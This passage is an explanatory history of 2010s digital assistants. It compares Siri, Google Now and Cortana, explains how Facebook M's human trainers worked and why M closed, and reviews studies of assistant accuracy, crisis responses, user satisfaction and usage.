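The products had become more alike by 2016, but their main design choices still differed.

| Choice | Siri | Google Now | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice or screen | Mainly voice | Mainly cards on a screen | Both, with typing prominent on computers |
| Waiting or volunteering | Mainly waiting | Mainly volunteering | Both |
| One device family or many | Apple devices only | Android, with a more limited version on iPhones | Windows, with more limited apps on iPhones and Android phones |
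| Character or plain service | A named character | A plain service | A named character from a video game |

Voice suited people whose hands were busy, such as drivers, and short commands that were slow to type. It worked less well for choosing from a list, because hearing the names of ten Chinese restaurants takes much longer than scanning them. A screen also helped people spot mistakes. Sarikaya notes that someone who asks about traffic and sees "US 101" knows that the software has recognised a road, whereas "u s one oh one" leaves room for doubt. Google Home had no screen, so its users had neither a list to scan nor a written check.

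An assistant that waits to be asked is useful only if its owner remembers to ask and knows what it can do. Cue admitted to Levy that he had not known Siri could predict sports results. Google Now avoided that problem by offering information unprompted, but its guesses interrupted people, and the wrong ones distracted them for no benefit.

Engineers also had trouble learning whether a card had helped, because someone who reads the temperature has no reason to tap the card. *Modeling User Interests for Zero-Query Ranking* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2016), a study of a large commercial assistant by a team mostly from Microsoft, counted a card as relevant if the user viewed it for at least ten seconds or clicked through and stayed for thirty. By this measure, ranking cards by people's past behaviour and interests performed significantly better than the ranking already in use. The measure is reasonable,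 but users may also spend ten seconds on a card that puzzles them, and a glance at the weather may take less.

Proactive help also required more personal information, which had consequences for privacy. By 2016 Apple also offered more proactive help. An iPhone could suggest apps, show where its owner had parked, or propose a calendar entry for an appointment it had found elsewhere. According to Sarikaya, none of the assistants on sale made decisions and acted on them without the user's confirmation.

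Because Apple controlled the whole device, it could design the iPhone's microphones and chips with Siri in mind. Tom Gruber's website lists the products Siri later reached, including watches, cars and the HomePod speaker. People who stayed with Apple could use Siri nearly everywhere, but they lost it if they switched to an Android phone.

Google and Microsoft also offered their assistants on other companies' phones, but in weaker versions. The 2013 iPhone release gave Google Now more potential users on Apple's devices than on Android, because most Android phones ran versions too old for it. But iPhone owners had to open Google's search app to see the cards, and some kinds of card worked only on Android. According to Search Engine Land, the app ranked around 150th in Apple's charts at the time. People with devices from several companies could use Google Now or Cortana across them, but had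 to find the assistant on each one.

Google gave Google Now's cards no personality. Microsoft named Cortana after the artificial intelligence in its *Halo* games and hired Jen Taylor, who voiced the character in the games, as the assistant's American voice. It gave developers templates and tools to keep the character consistent across services, and Cortana had a separate service for small talk. Apple also treated the voice as part of the product. With iOS 10, in 2016, it used neural networks to make Siri's speech smoother. Gruber, who helped design Siri, told Levy that people trusted a better voice more and used it more, but he gave no figures.

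Siri's and Cortana's characters made it easier to start talking, but did not show users which requests would work. Sarikaya and colleagues considered the main scientific difficulty to be that users could say anything and the software had to respond. A user might get a joke from Siri or Cortana and then find that it could not carry out a simple errand. Google Now's users had less reason to expect conversation, and they could swipe away irrelevant cards.

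## How did Facebook M work, and why did it close?

When Facebook M's software could not carry out a request, a person took over, whereas Siri and Cortana showed a page of web links. This let M do things its rivals could not, such as argue with a user's cable company, but it also meant that each new user would add to Facebook's labour costs until software could do most of the work alone. Facebook never explained why it closed M in January 2018. The published evidence suggests that labour costs were the reason, because the software seems to have handled only a minority of requests, and the people building it could not say when that would change.

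### Software drafted and people decided

M's language software came from Wit.ai, a start-up that Facebook bought in January 2015. Wit.ai gave developers free tools for adding spoken or typed commands to their own products, and Opus Research (2015) reported that more than 6,000 had signed up. Its co-founder Alex Lebrun had earlier started VirtuOz, a chatbot maker that he sold to Nuance, the company behind Siri's original speech recognition. According to Speech Technology's *The 2016 Speech Industry Luminaries* (2016), he remained head of Wit.ai at Facebook and also led the dozens of contractors, known as trainers, who checked the software's answers.

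Suppose a user wrote, "Send my mother some tulips in Austin." M handled the message roughly like this:

1. Facebook's servers received the text, and the software worked out the intent (order flowers) and the details (tulips, Austin).
2. The software drafted one or more replies, such as a question about the budget.
3. A trainer read the drafts and sent one if it made sense. If none did, the trainer wrote a new reply.
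4. When the conversation reached the point of action, a trainer could do the task by hand, which might mean research or a phone call to a shop.
5. Facebook recorded what the trainer had done and used it as training data.

The user saw only a conversation with M, but contractors were reading the requests. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explains how the contractors' review of the software's drafts produced data. Approving a draft marked the software's answer as a good one, and rewriting it gave the software a better answer to learn from. Facebook also recorded the work contractors did by hand. "Everything the trainers do, we record every step," Lebrun said, in a remark that Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* discussed in October 2015.

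Checking a draft is quicker than writing a reply, but a person still has to read every message. Letting the software send replies unchecked saves more work. M could do this by January 2017, according to Climateer Investing's *OK Facebook* (2017), a repost of part of a longer article. The software estimated how likely its reply was to be right, sent it if the estimate was high, and called in a trainer if it was low.

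Even with better language software, M would still have had reason to keep people involved. Smith (2015), in *Facebook's digital assistant blends AI with customer service staff*, pointed out that M also needed people to approve purchases and check that they were reasonable and legal. A bad restaurant recommendation does the user little harm, but an order for 200 tulips instead of 20 costs somebody money, so the software needed a much higher level of confidence before it could place orders alone.

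### From thousands of examples to a million

Smith named two statistical methods behind Wit.ai's software, both well established by 2015. A maximum entropy classifier sorts messages into categories, such as "order flowers" or "book a table", using probabilities that fit the training examples and assume as little else as possible. A conditional random field labels each word in a sentence, taking the neighbouring labels into account, so it can mark "Austin" as a destination because it follows "in".

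Both methods can work with fairly little data because engineers choose the clues in advance. An engineer might have the software check whether a word follows "to" or "in", so the software only has to learn how much weight to give each clue. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, also learns which clues to use. It can pick up patterns that no engineer thought of, but it needs far more examples. With too few, it tends to memorise them.

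Lebrun therefore planned to start M with the older methods and thousands of examples, then move to deep learning when the trainers had produced about a million. The trainers would be most expensive at the start, and their work would gradually make them unnecessary, though Lebrun still expected to need them for years.

Facebook's researchers had already added one deep learning technique, the memory network. Weston's *Memory Networks for Language Understanding* defines it as a model that combines a large memory with a learning component. The network stores pieces of text, scores each one for how well it matches a new question, and uses the best matches to produce an answer. In an early demonstration, Facebook gave such a network a short synopsis of *The Lord of the Rings* and asked it questions about the plot.

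Conversation requires this kind of memory because phrases like "the same as last time" or "make it fifty dollars" can't be understood without the earlier messages. Facebook reported in November 2015 that memory networks had sped up M's learning. Its example was the two questions M asked at the start of a flower order, about budget and destination.

M's two opening questions about a flower order were a modest result, since any florist's order form includes them. But M had learned them from data, without a programmer writing them in. Siri's engineers built a model for each task by hand, and Facebook could have avoided that work if its method had done as well on other requests. Facebook gave no figures for the improvement, though, and after the two questions M still had to find a florist, choose a bouquet, pay and deal with any problem on the day.

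Weston's larger argument was that assistants such as Siri, Google Now and Cortana joined separate modules together, and that a single system trained from end to end would do better in the long run. Two years into M's test, such a system was still a research goal. Lebrun, Bottou and Baroni (2017), in *The long game towards understanding dialog*, wrote that most dialogue systems still followed scripts. Machine learning might interpret the request, but hand-written rules generally decided what happened next. They expected natural conversation to need several research breakthroughs. M's practical contribution was to let Facebook's researchers try their evaluation tools on models in a working product.

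### Why the freedom to ask anything made automation hard

Cortana's engineers could measure its accuracy in each domain it covered, but M had no set list of domains. Its testers booked flights and restaurants, but they also asked for drawings, and M once sent parrots to a news organisation that competed with BuzzFeed. Facebook employees ordered piñatas for birthday parties. Software learns from repetition, and arranging a parrot delivery gave it only one example of a task that might never come up again.

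M's best performances also gave people a reason to ask for harder things. Fortune (2015) described how Alex Kantrowitz, a BuzzFeed reporter, booked a flight from San Francisco entirely through M. In another of his conversations, M picked up on vague hints and combined details from several messages. Quartz wrote that humans had clearly taken over by the end of that exchange, and that some tests that seemed to rely on software went badly. Users could not tell which abilities belonged to the software, so they did not limit their requests to what it could handle.

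Computers still had trouble understanding ordinary sentences. The first Winograd Schema Challenge, held in 2016, tested whether programs could tell what "it" refers to in sentences such as "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small". The best program got 58% of 60 sentences right, against 90% for people and 44% for random guessing. People arranging a delivery by text message use pronouns like this all the time.

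A request also takes several replies, and errors add up over a conversation. Suppose that ordering flowers takes six replies, that the software gets each one right 80% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it completes the order with no help is then

0.80⁶ ≈ 0.26

If an order takes six replies and errors are independent, an assistant that writes four good replies out of five would finish only about a quarter of its orders without human help. To finish 99% of them, it would need to get about 99.8% of its replies right. Real errors are not independent, because some requests are easy throughout and others are hard throughout, but an assistant can still write mostly good replies and leave many tasks unfinished.

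The Information reported in 2016 that Facebook's AI researchers at first thought M would need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a restaurant without human help, and that the estimate later grew to many millions. The numbers are uncertain because they come from one person with knowledge of the planning, but the increase fits what Facebook's own staff said in public. In an April 2017 MIT Technology Review interview quoted by Big Medium, Laurent Landowski, another of Wit.ai's founders and by then M's leader, said the team sometimes talked of three or five years, "But maybe it's 10 years or more."

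M's test was too small to reach the higher estimate, though reports of its size differ. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) gave about 2,000 users, while another published figure is 10,000 by April 2017. The MIT Technology Review passage that Big Medium quoted that month mentions "a few thousand", which is closer to the lower figure.

If 2,000 people each made one request a week, and one request in ten was for a restaurant, M would receive 10,400 restaurant requests a year. Collecting tens of thousands would take a few years, and collecting five million would take about 480 years, or 96 years with 10,000 users. Admitting more people would have produced data faster, but each new user also needed the trainers' time, so Facebook had to pay for a much larger service before it could find out whether the service would ever become cheap.

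### The 30 percent estimate

The most widely repeated claim about M is that software alone never completed more than 30% of requests. *Wired* reported this estimate after M closed, attributing it to a single unnamed source. Some later accounts dropped the attribution and stated as fact that people had handled at least 70% of requests. The source may have been well placed to know, but Facebook published no automation rate to check the estimate against.

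A similar number had appeared a year earlier for the chatbots that businesses ran on Messenger. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate*, The Information reported in February 2017 that these bots together fulfilled 30% of requests without a human stepping in. (Dice's *Bots* quotes the same report as "with human agents", almost certainly a slip for "without".) The bots belonged to many companies, whereas M was Facebook's own assistant, so the 2017 figure doesn't independently confirm the estimate for M. Somebody may have confused the two, but nothing published establishes that.

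In the 2017 report *How Messenger and "M" Are Shifting Gears*, Weinberg wrote that both the bots and M had difficulty fulfilling requests without human help. This is weaker evidence than a percentage, but it was published while M was still running and agrees with the later estimate.

David Marcus, who ran Messenger, gave a more favourable account during the test. He said M already had plenty of automation and "fiercely" disputed that it was a mechanical turk, a person pretending to be a machine. His description may be compatible with the 30% figure, because a request counted towards the automation rate only if nobody had to help, even though the software drafted a reply to every message.

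### What M would have cost at full size

At its launch M had "a few dozen" trainers for a few hundred users, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. That is roughly one trainer for every ten people. The ratio exaggerates the long-term cost, because a small service that runs day and night needs a minimum staff and new users like to experiment. A more generous calculation starts from the work itself:

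trainers = users × requests per week × minutes per request × (1 − automation rate) ÷ 2,400

A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes. If all of Messenger's 700 million users in 2015 made one request a week, and each request not handled by software took a trainer five minutes, one trainer could serve 480 people without automation, far more than each trainer served at the launch.

| Automation rate | Human work per week | Full-time trainers |
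|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3 million hours | 1.46 million |
| 30% | 40.8 million hours | 1.02 million |
| 90% | 5.8 million hours | 146,000 |
| 99% | 583,000 hours | 14,600 |
| 99.7% | 175,000 hours | 4,400 |

These assumptions could make the estimates too high or too low. Many Messenger users would never have asked M for anything, and if only one in ten did so each week, every number in the table would fall by 90%. But five minutes is short for a call to a cable company, and Messenger had 1.2 billion users by April 2017. That many users would raise the total at 30% automation to about 1.75 million trainers.

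Marcus expected to employ "thousands" of trainers over time. On these assumptions, keeping the number below 10,000 would have required an automation rate above 99.3%. Facebook wrote in November 2015 that, to reach billions of people, the software would have to handle the majority of requests with no human assistance, but 51% automation would still have required about 715,000 trainers.

Commissions on purchases might have offset M's labor costs. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, five minutes of work costs $1.25, so the average request would cost Facebook about 88 cents with 30% automation and just over one cent with 99%. A commission on a flight or a bouquet could cover 88 cents, but a question about hiking trails brings in nothing, and M's appeal was that people could ask for either. Facebook could have charged users or limited M to requests that led to a sale, but either choice would have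 made M a different product from the free assistant Facebook wanted to give to billions of people.

### The closure

Facebook told M's testers on 8 January 2018 that the service would end on 19 January. The trainers had answered requests around the clock for more than two years, and Facebook said it would offer them other roles. At the time, Facebook was adding 4,000 content moderators to its existing 3,500. The Register asked why M was closing, how many people had worked behind it and how much it had cost. Facebook would not answer, saying only that it had launched M to "learn what people needed and expected of an assistant" and had learned a lot.

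By September 2018, Facebook was describing the original M as an experiment that it had never intended to compete with Siri and similar assistants, according to Business Insider's *Facebook scrapped plans to have AI order you lunch and book vacations*. The first part of that description is fair, since Facebook had called M a small test from the beginning. Using people to stand in for unfinished software is a sensible way to find out what users want. Big Medium's writer, who designed chatbots, used this method and recommended it, partly because it shows whether there is demand before a company spends money on the technology.

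The second half is hard to reconcile with what Facebook said while M was running. In November 2015 it wrote that it would ultimately like to bring the service to billions of people, and Marcus told BuzzFeed News that M had a good chance of growing, "otherwise we wouldn't be doing it". He is unlikely to have planned for thousands of trainers if he had wanted only a research sample. M was both an experiment and a product in development, and the results of the experiment were bad for the product.

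### What survived as M Suggestions

Facebook had already launched the replacement. On 6 April 2017 it gave all Messenger users in the United States M Suggestions. *M Now Offers Suggestions to Make Your Messenger Experience More Useful* (Landowski and El Moujahid, 2017) presented this as a completely automated version of M. The software looked for signs of intent in people's chats with one another and, without being asked, offered a matching Messenger feature, such as a sticker when someone wrote "thank you" or a payment when friends discussed money. It could also suggest sharing a location, making a plan or starting a group poll. Facebook later added suggestions for birthday wishes, voice and video calls, and short ready-made replies.

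This design avoided the problem that had made M expensive. M had to respond to whatever people asked, whereas M Suggestions only had to act when a conversation matched one of a few actions. Opus Research (2017) pointed out that these actions, such as hailing a ride, were easy to automate because they followed a pattern with little variation. Facebook kept M's commercial aim on a smaller scale. Weinberg reported that, after two years of little success with commerce on Messenger, Facebook wanted to place buttons in friends' conversations when they seemed about to book a restaurant or buy tickets. An outside company would then complete the booking or purchase, which M's trainers had done by hand.

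By November 2017 more than 100 million people a month were interacting with M Suggestions, according to Facebook. Landowski said the change came because people on Messenger wanted help with their conversations more than an assistant to talk to. The numbers don't show whether he was right, because Facebook put M Suggestions in front of everyone in several countries and let only a few thousand people try M. "Interacting" may also mean only tapping a sticker. In the same interview, Landowski gave the other reason for the change, that it was hard to build a fully automated assistant "that can do everything".

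Wit.ai outlived M as well. More than 45,000 developers were using its tools by 2016, and Facebook's *Using Natural Language Processing to Enhance Your Messenger Conversations* (May 2018) still promoted them, alongside a new M suggestion that offered to translate messages. Translation was a more substantial service than stickers, and like the rest of M Suggestions it worked without a trainer completing each request.

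M's suggestions could be badly wrong. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* reported that when one of the outlet's journalists was discussing a novel with drained corpses in it, M suggested that she and her friend make dinner plans. But she could ignore the suggestion, and nobody at Facebook had to book a table.

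## How well did the assistants work, and who used them?

M's trainers knew whether an errand had succeeded because they often placed the orders themselves. Researchers who tested Siri, Google Now and Cortana mostly measured narrower things, such as whether an assistant answered a factual question correctly, recognised a medical emergency or satisfied its user. An assistant could do well on any of these measures without being able to book a table.

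### Factual questions

In October 2014 the digital marketing firm Stone Temple put 3,086 spoken questions to Siri, to Cortana on a Windows phone, and to the Google app on an iPhone, which included Google Now. Its report is now available as Perficient's *The Great Knowledge Box Showdown* (2014). Staff counted how often each product displayed a knowledge panel, a box meant to answer the question directly, and judged whether the panel answered it completely. Windows Central's *Google Now voice search edges out Siri and Cortana in comparison* gave the main figures, and the last column below is calculated from them.

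| Assistant | Questions that produced a panel | Panels that fully answered the question | Full answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Now | 1,795 | 88% | about 51% |
| Siri | 908 | 53% | about 16% |
| Cortana | 630 | 40% | about 8% |

Google's lead is too large to be an accident of scoring, but the study's design probably exaggerated it. Stone Temple chose questions it thought likely to produce a panel, and its interest in the subject began with Google's Knowledge Graph. The scoring was also strict. An assistant asked the age of the Great Wall of China got no credit for a panel giving its completion date, because the user would still have to work out the age.

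Some of Cortana's failures came from the way Microsoft had connected it to Bing. The testers took 234 questions that Cortana had answered only partly and typed them into Bing, which answered 78 in full. Siri's errors sometimes reflected its origins as a program for finding services. When a tester asked what a cardiologist does, Siri listed two nearby cardiologists.

In December 2013, Gene Munster, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, gave both Siri and Google Now a C+ for interpreting spoken questions and answering them correctly (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013, *Apple's Siri went to a C+ from C*). A year earlier, Siri had earned a C and Google Now a D−. Stone Temple's test, ten months after the C+ grades, gave Google Now a lead of three to one. Google may have pulled ahead in that time, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

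Google's products still did well after the Assistant replaced Google Now. In *User Experience Comparison of Intelligent Personal Assistants*, Berdasco, López and colleagues (2019) had 92 people evaluate four assistants, and found Google Assistant and Alexa significantly better than Siri and Cortana. The study measured user experience, not how many facts the assistants got right.

Stone Temple pointed out that it had compared knowledge panels, not personal assistants. Its test did not cover setting alarms, sending messages or booking tables.

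### Health emergencies and crises

In *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health*, Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016) tested how Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Samsung's S Voice replied to requests where a bad answer could do harm. In December 2015 and January 2016, they spoke nine sentences to 68 phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some on display in shops and some their own. Three sentences were about mental health, three about violence and three about physical symptoms.

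The researchers scored each reply on whether the assistant recognised the problem, responded respectfully and referred the person to a specific contact, such as a helpline. A page of web results received no points. The table shows the results for five of the sentences.

| Sentence | Siri | Google Now | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to commit suicide" | Gave a helpline and offered to call it | Gave a helpline | Web search |
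| "I am depressed" | Sympathetic reply, no helpline | Web search | Sympathetic reply on some occasions, no helpline |
| "I was raped" | Not recognised | Not recognised | Gave a sexual assault hotline |
| "I was beaten up by my husband" | Not recognised | Not recognised | Not recognised |
| "I am having a heart attack" | Referred to emergency services and nearby medical facilities | Not recognised | Not recognised |

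Siri gave a useful contact in response to four of the nine sentences, Google Now and Cortana to one each, and S Voice to none. At least once, S Voice answered "My head hurts" with "It's on your shoulders."

All four assistants could repeat the sentences exactly, so these failures came from not working out what the person needed, rather than from mishearing. The uneven results suggest that each company had prepared replies for particular sentences. Cortana had a hotline for rape but none for suicide, while Siri had one for suicide but none for rape. Siri also responded to a heart attack, a headache and a sore foot in much the same way.

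In a pilot with 65 phones, the researchers had found that the speaker's sex and tone of voice made no difference to the replies. But they used fixed wording, and people in distress may speak less directly. They also repeated each sentence until no new reply appeared, then listed every reply, so the results show which replies an assistant could give but not how often it gave each one. The study also could not show whether a person who received a helpline number would have called it.

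### How satisfied were Cortana's users?

Microsoft's Cortana logs did not record whether users got what they wanted. To find out, its researchers and their university colleagues ran two studies in which they gave 60 people a Windows phone in a quiet room and asked them to rate their experience on a five-point scale.

*Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues, 2016) compared three kinds of task: controlling the phone, such as sending a text or turning off the Wi-Fi; searching the web for facts, such as a sports score; and holding longer conversations, such as choosing a holiday destination, checking its weather, finding a hotel and getting directions. On average, participants rated controlling the phone 4.5 out of 5 and finding information 3.7.

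This study came closer than the others to measuring whether assistants got things done, because participants also reported whether they had completed each task. The correlation between completion and satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent relationship, was 0.59 for phone control but only 0.10 for both web searches and conversations. Satisfaction was much more strongly correlated with effort, at −0.80 for conversations, so people tended to be less satisfied when a task took more work.

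The 0.10 figure is low partly because nearly everyone reported finishing their tasks, so completion cannot explain why some people were happier than others. But finishing could take a lot of effort. The three longest conversations, each with at least three parts, took 1,355 requests in total, or about 7.5 per person per task, compared with about two for a question about the weather. If Cortana lost track of the conversation near the end, the user had to start again.

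Kiseleva and colleagues also found that people were often satisfied without clicking on a result. Their web tasks produced 607 queries, 576 of which led to no clicks, but people rated nearly three-quarters of the tasks as satisfactory. Answers such as a converted measurement appeared on the results page. The researchers had chosen tasks that would encourage people to finish without clicking, so the proportion of queries without clicks does not apply to ordinary use. Still, some of the people who ignored Cortana's links in Khan and Sarikaya's logs had probably found what they wanted.

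The high ratings reflect how well Cortana worked for technically trained people who had just learned what to ask, in a room without background noise. The participants were interns and employees at a US technology company, and 82% had studied computer science. Many had hardly used Cortana before, but before they began, they watched a video showing what it could do, and the researchers had already installed the apps and songs they would need. The researchers went too far in treating the ratings as a sign of the technology's maturity and an explanation for its growing popularity.

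Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues, in *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, had run a similar study with 60 interns, each of whom did ten tasks. Their results agree with Miner's finding that understanding was a bigger problem than hearing. For tasks on the phone, satisfaction correlated at 0.77 with how well people thought Cortana had understood their intent, and at 0.54 with how well it had recognised their words. For web searches, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.37.

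They wanted to estimate satisfaction from logs, without asking anyone. In one session, a user asked for directions to Clark's pharmacy, and Cortana heard "Send me the directions to block sponsee" and offered to search the web for it. The user said no and had to repeat the request. A refusal like this is a sign of trouble, whereas a session that ends with Cortana carrying out a command has probably gone well. The software treated each session as a sequence of such actions, S, and calculated

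P(satisfied | S) ∝ P(satisfied) × P(S | satisfied)

The last term is the probability of seeing that sequence in a session that people rated as satisfactory. The software calculated it one action at a time, estimating how likely each action was given the two before it. It did the same for unsatisfactory sessions and chose the more probable label. On phone tasks the method scored about 0.79 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It gave Microsoft a cheap way to monitor Cortana, but it predicted only satisfaction, and users can be satisfied without having completed their task.

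### What people asked for

Jiang and colleagues also sorted 70,000 Cortana sessions by type, all from April 2014, the month of its launch. Web searches made up 30.7% of the sessions and chat made up 21.4%. The most common chat request was "tell me a joke". People used most of the rest to control the phone, make calls, send messages, find places, set alarms or check the weather. The sample came mainly from developers trying out a new product, which may explain why they chatted with it so much. The common requests included "play music", "call mom" and "wake me up", but no bookings or purchases.

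Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 people who had used an assistant regularly for at least a month. Ten used Siri, five Google Now and one Cortana, including two who used both Siri and Google Now. Most used their assistant every day, mainly to check the weather and, less often, to set reminders. Only one preferred the assistant to other ways of doing things on the phone.

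Almost all of them had started by playing with the assistant, looking for the jokes its designers had hidden in it. When they moved on to real tasks, they learned to drop unnecessary words and speak slowly. For example, "should I take an umbrella" might become just "weather". They stopped asking for an important task after the assistant had failed at it a few times, usually between two and six. One user, Sarah, gave Siri the benefit of the doubt before she decided that "you're always going to be rubbish". Another, Allan, gave up after trying several times to get Siri to book cinema tickets.

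People were also less willing to use an assistant for tasks where a mistake would matter more. A wrong weather forecast is easy to ignore, but several people would not let the assistant make phone calls because it might ring the wrong person. Half of those interviewed said they didn't know what their assistant could do.

The two most committed users did more, but only after a lot of preparation. Before Siri could remind Graham to call his mother when he arrived at his father's house, he had to tell it who his parents were and make sure his contacts included their addresses. People with less technical knowledge tended to expect more of the assistant at first, and often blamed themselves when it failed.

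Fourteen interviews can show how people came to rely on a few commands, but not how common each reason was. For example, four of the five women said their assistant could not reliably recognise their voice, and fewer of the men had that problem. Miner's pilot, with two men and two women, found no difference between the sexes in the replies they received. Both groups are too small to show whether the assistants worked differently for men and women.

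Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017), in *What can I help you with?*, studied people who had tried Siri and mostly stopped using it. They cite a survey in which 98% of iPhone users had used Siri but only 30% used it regularly. Their 20 participants, most of them students, each tried six everyday tasks, including sending a text, setting a reminder and getting directions. Siri impressed some of them, but people often needed several tries, and it gave some of them directions to the wrong place. The study did not report how many tasks people completed.

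These participants thought Siri would be most useful when their hands were busy, which was also the main use among Luger and Sellen's regular users. But Siri often sent them back to the screen. When one person asked it to text John, Siri told them to tap the right John in a list.

### Voice commands in the car

Driving is the most obvious case in which people cannot use their hands. *The Smartphone and the Driver's Cognitive Workload* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2015) compared Siri, Google Now and Cortana on the road. The journal version, published under the same title in 2017, reports that people drove an instrumented car through suburban streets while using each assistant to place calls, choose music or send texts. The researchers estimated mental effort partly from video of the driving and partly from a second task that drivers did at the same time.

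All three assistants were highly distracting, though Google Now was slightly less so, according to the University of Utah, where the researchers worked. Distraction could last up to 20 seconds after the driver finished with the phone, and a car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 730 feet in that time. A driver could therefore send a text by voice and rate the experience highly while driving less safely. A test that counted only completed tasks would not have measured this loss of safety.

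### How many people used them?

Published user numbers are hard to compare because they were gathered in different ways. *Perspectives for Evaluating Conversational AI* (Jadeja and Varia, 2017) reproduced a table from the research firm Verto, which tracked a panel of people's app use in May 2016 and May 2017. The technology research firm Gartner (2016) surveyed 3,021 people in the United States, Britain and China. Adobe surveyed 400 Americans who owned a smartphone or tablet, and Digital Trends reported the results in *Facebook M will rival Siri, Google Now, Cortana* (2015). Google and Microsoft announced their own figures at developer conferences, and Digital Trends' *BUILD 2016* (2016) reported Microsoft's.

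| Source | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verto | 48.7 million, then 41.4 million | People who used Siri in a month | May 2016, May 2017 |
| Gartner | 42% in the US, 32% in Britain | People who had used any assistant on a smartphone in three months | Late 2016 |
| Adobe | 33% | US device owners who had used any assistant in 30 days | Late 2015 |
| Google | 20% | Share of queries in its mobile app that people spoke | May 2016 |
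| Microsoft | 1 million a day | Spoken questions to Cortana | March 2016 |

These numbers cannot be added together, because some count people and others count queries or questions. Even the figures for people overlap, since someone with an iPhone and a Windows computer may use both Siri and Cortana. The numbers also cannot be used to rank the assistants. Google's 20% measures how people entered their searches, and dictating a search is not the same as asking an assistant to do something. Engadget's *Google debuts Assistant, a conversational AI helper* (2016) also broadened the definition by describing the 20% as a share of Google's mobile searches, which would include searches in a phone's web browser.

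In the panel's data, Cortana had 0.2 million monthly users in May 2016, with an average of 14 sessions each, or about 90,000 sessions a day in total. At roughly 2.4 requests per session, the average for phone tasks in Jiang's study, that is about 220,000 requests a day, less than a quarter of the million that Microsoft had announced two months earlier. Both figures could be right, because the panel probably left out people outside the United States and may have left out Windows computers. Its percentages imply a population of about 215 million, close to the number of American smartphone owners.

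The panel's categories are also hard to interpret. It lists 4.5 million users of "Google Home" in May 2016, months before the speaker went on sale, so the figure must be for something else, perhaps an app. Google Now appears only as "Google Now Launcher", an app for the Android home screen with 0.1 million users or fewer. Most people reached Google Now through Google's search app, so the panel does not show how many used it.

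Gartner reported that 54% of American and British respondents had used Siri in the previous three months, but that only 42% of Americans and 32% of Britons had used any assistant, so the 54% probably refers only to people who used assistants. Gartner also reported that more than 37% used an assistant at least once a day. If that meant all respondents, almost everyone who had used an assistant in those three months would have been using one daily. If it meant 37% of assistant users, about 14% of all respondents were daily users, which fits the interviews and the Siri survey much better.

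Comparing the same measure in the same panel a year apart is safer. Between May 2016 and May 2017, the number of monthly Siri users fell by 15%, and the average number of sessions per user fell from 14 to 5. Total monthly sessions therefore fell by roughly 70%, from about 680 million to 210 million. A drop this steep may partly reflect a change in how the panel detected Siri, but nothing in the table suggests that people were making it a habit. Alexa grew from 0.8 million users to 2.6 million, though from a much smaller base.

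### Gartner's forecast for 2019

On 21 December 2016, Gartner predicted that assistants would handle 20% of smartphone interactions by 2019. It expected that assistants would progress from setting alarms and finding information to completing transactions, and that many apps would become subordinate to them.

The forecast is hard to test because Gartner's announcement did not define "interaction", which could mean a tap, a session in an app or a whole task. The announcement also discussed people paying bills and hailing cabs by text in WeChat. If Gartner counted those as interactions with an assistant, China could have come much closer to 20% than Siri's figures suggest.

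A rough calculation shows how far Americans were from 20% in 2017. If each interaction is one session and a person uses their phone ten times a day, which is a low estimate, they have about 300 sessions a month, and assistants would need to account for 60 of them. Dividing the total sessions for all products in the panel's May 2017 table by the whole population the panel represented gives about four per person that month. Sessions can be added across products, unlike users, because each session belongs to a single product.

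The total leaves out most use of Google's assistant. Even if including it had tripled the total, use would have had to grow about fivefold in the two years left before Gartner's deadline.

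## What was it worth to be the default?

People used their assistants for only a small part of what they did on their devices, but the companies still competed over where requests began. The clearest case of 2016 came on 28 April, when Microsoft restricted the Cortana search box, beside the Start button in Windows 10, to searching the web with Bing and opening the results in Edge, its own browser. Windows 10 was running on 270 million devices at the time, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Limits Cortana to Edge and Bing on Windows 10* (2016).

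### Cortana, Bing and Edge

Microsoft had designed Cortana to search with Bing. *Microsoft Forces Cortana and Google to Break Up* (Cipriani, 2016) explains how some people got around this by making Google's Chrome their default browser and installing an extension that sent Cortana's searches to another search engine. Microsoft put a stop to this with a change on its own servers. eWeek's reporter got Cortana's results in Chrome one morning and in Edge later that day. VentureBeat thought it odd that Microsoft had skipped its usual trial with Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test new versions of Windows.

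Microsoft's *Delivering Personalized Search Experiences in Windows 10 through Cortana* (2016) justified the change on the grounds that Cortana, Bing and Edge had to work together to complete a task. It gave four examples:

- Someone searches for Pizza Hut and opens its website in Edge, where Cortana shows the nearest branches.
- Someone searches for "Bluetooth not working", and Bing offers a help video available only on Windows 10.
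- Someone shopping for a black dress in Edge runs an image search in Bing, then asks Cortana about one of the dresses.
- Someone searches for Best Buy and opens the retailer's website, where Cortana offers coupons.

These examples support only part of the argument. The first and last depend on Edge, but any search engine could have led people to the two websites. The Bluetooth video depends on Bing, and Microsoft's description doesn't explain why it would need Edge. The dress example uses all three products, but it starts in the browser, so a rule about the search box doesn't affect it. VentureBeat accepted that some of Cortana's features needed Edge, but pointed out that Microsoft had also captured all the searches that worked just as well elsewhere.

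Microsoft had a better example in an unreleased feature. Someone would ask Cortana for tickets to a Rihanna concert, and it would find suitable seats and offer to buy them. The search engine, web page and assistant would need to share information about the purchase, much as they had in the Dublin hotel demonstration a month earlier. But Microsoft could have required Edge and Bing for that feature alone when it was ready.

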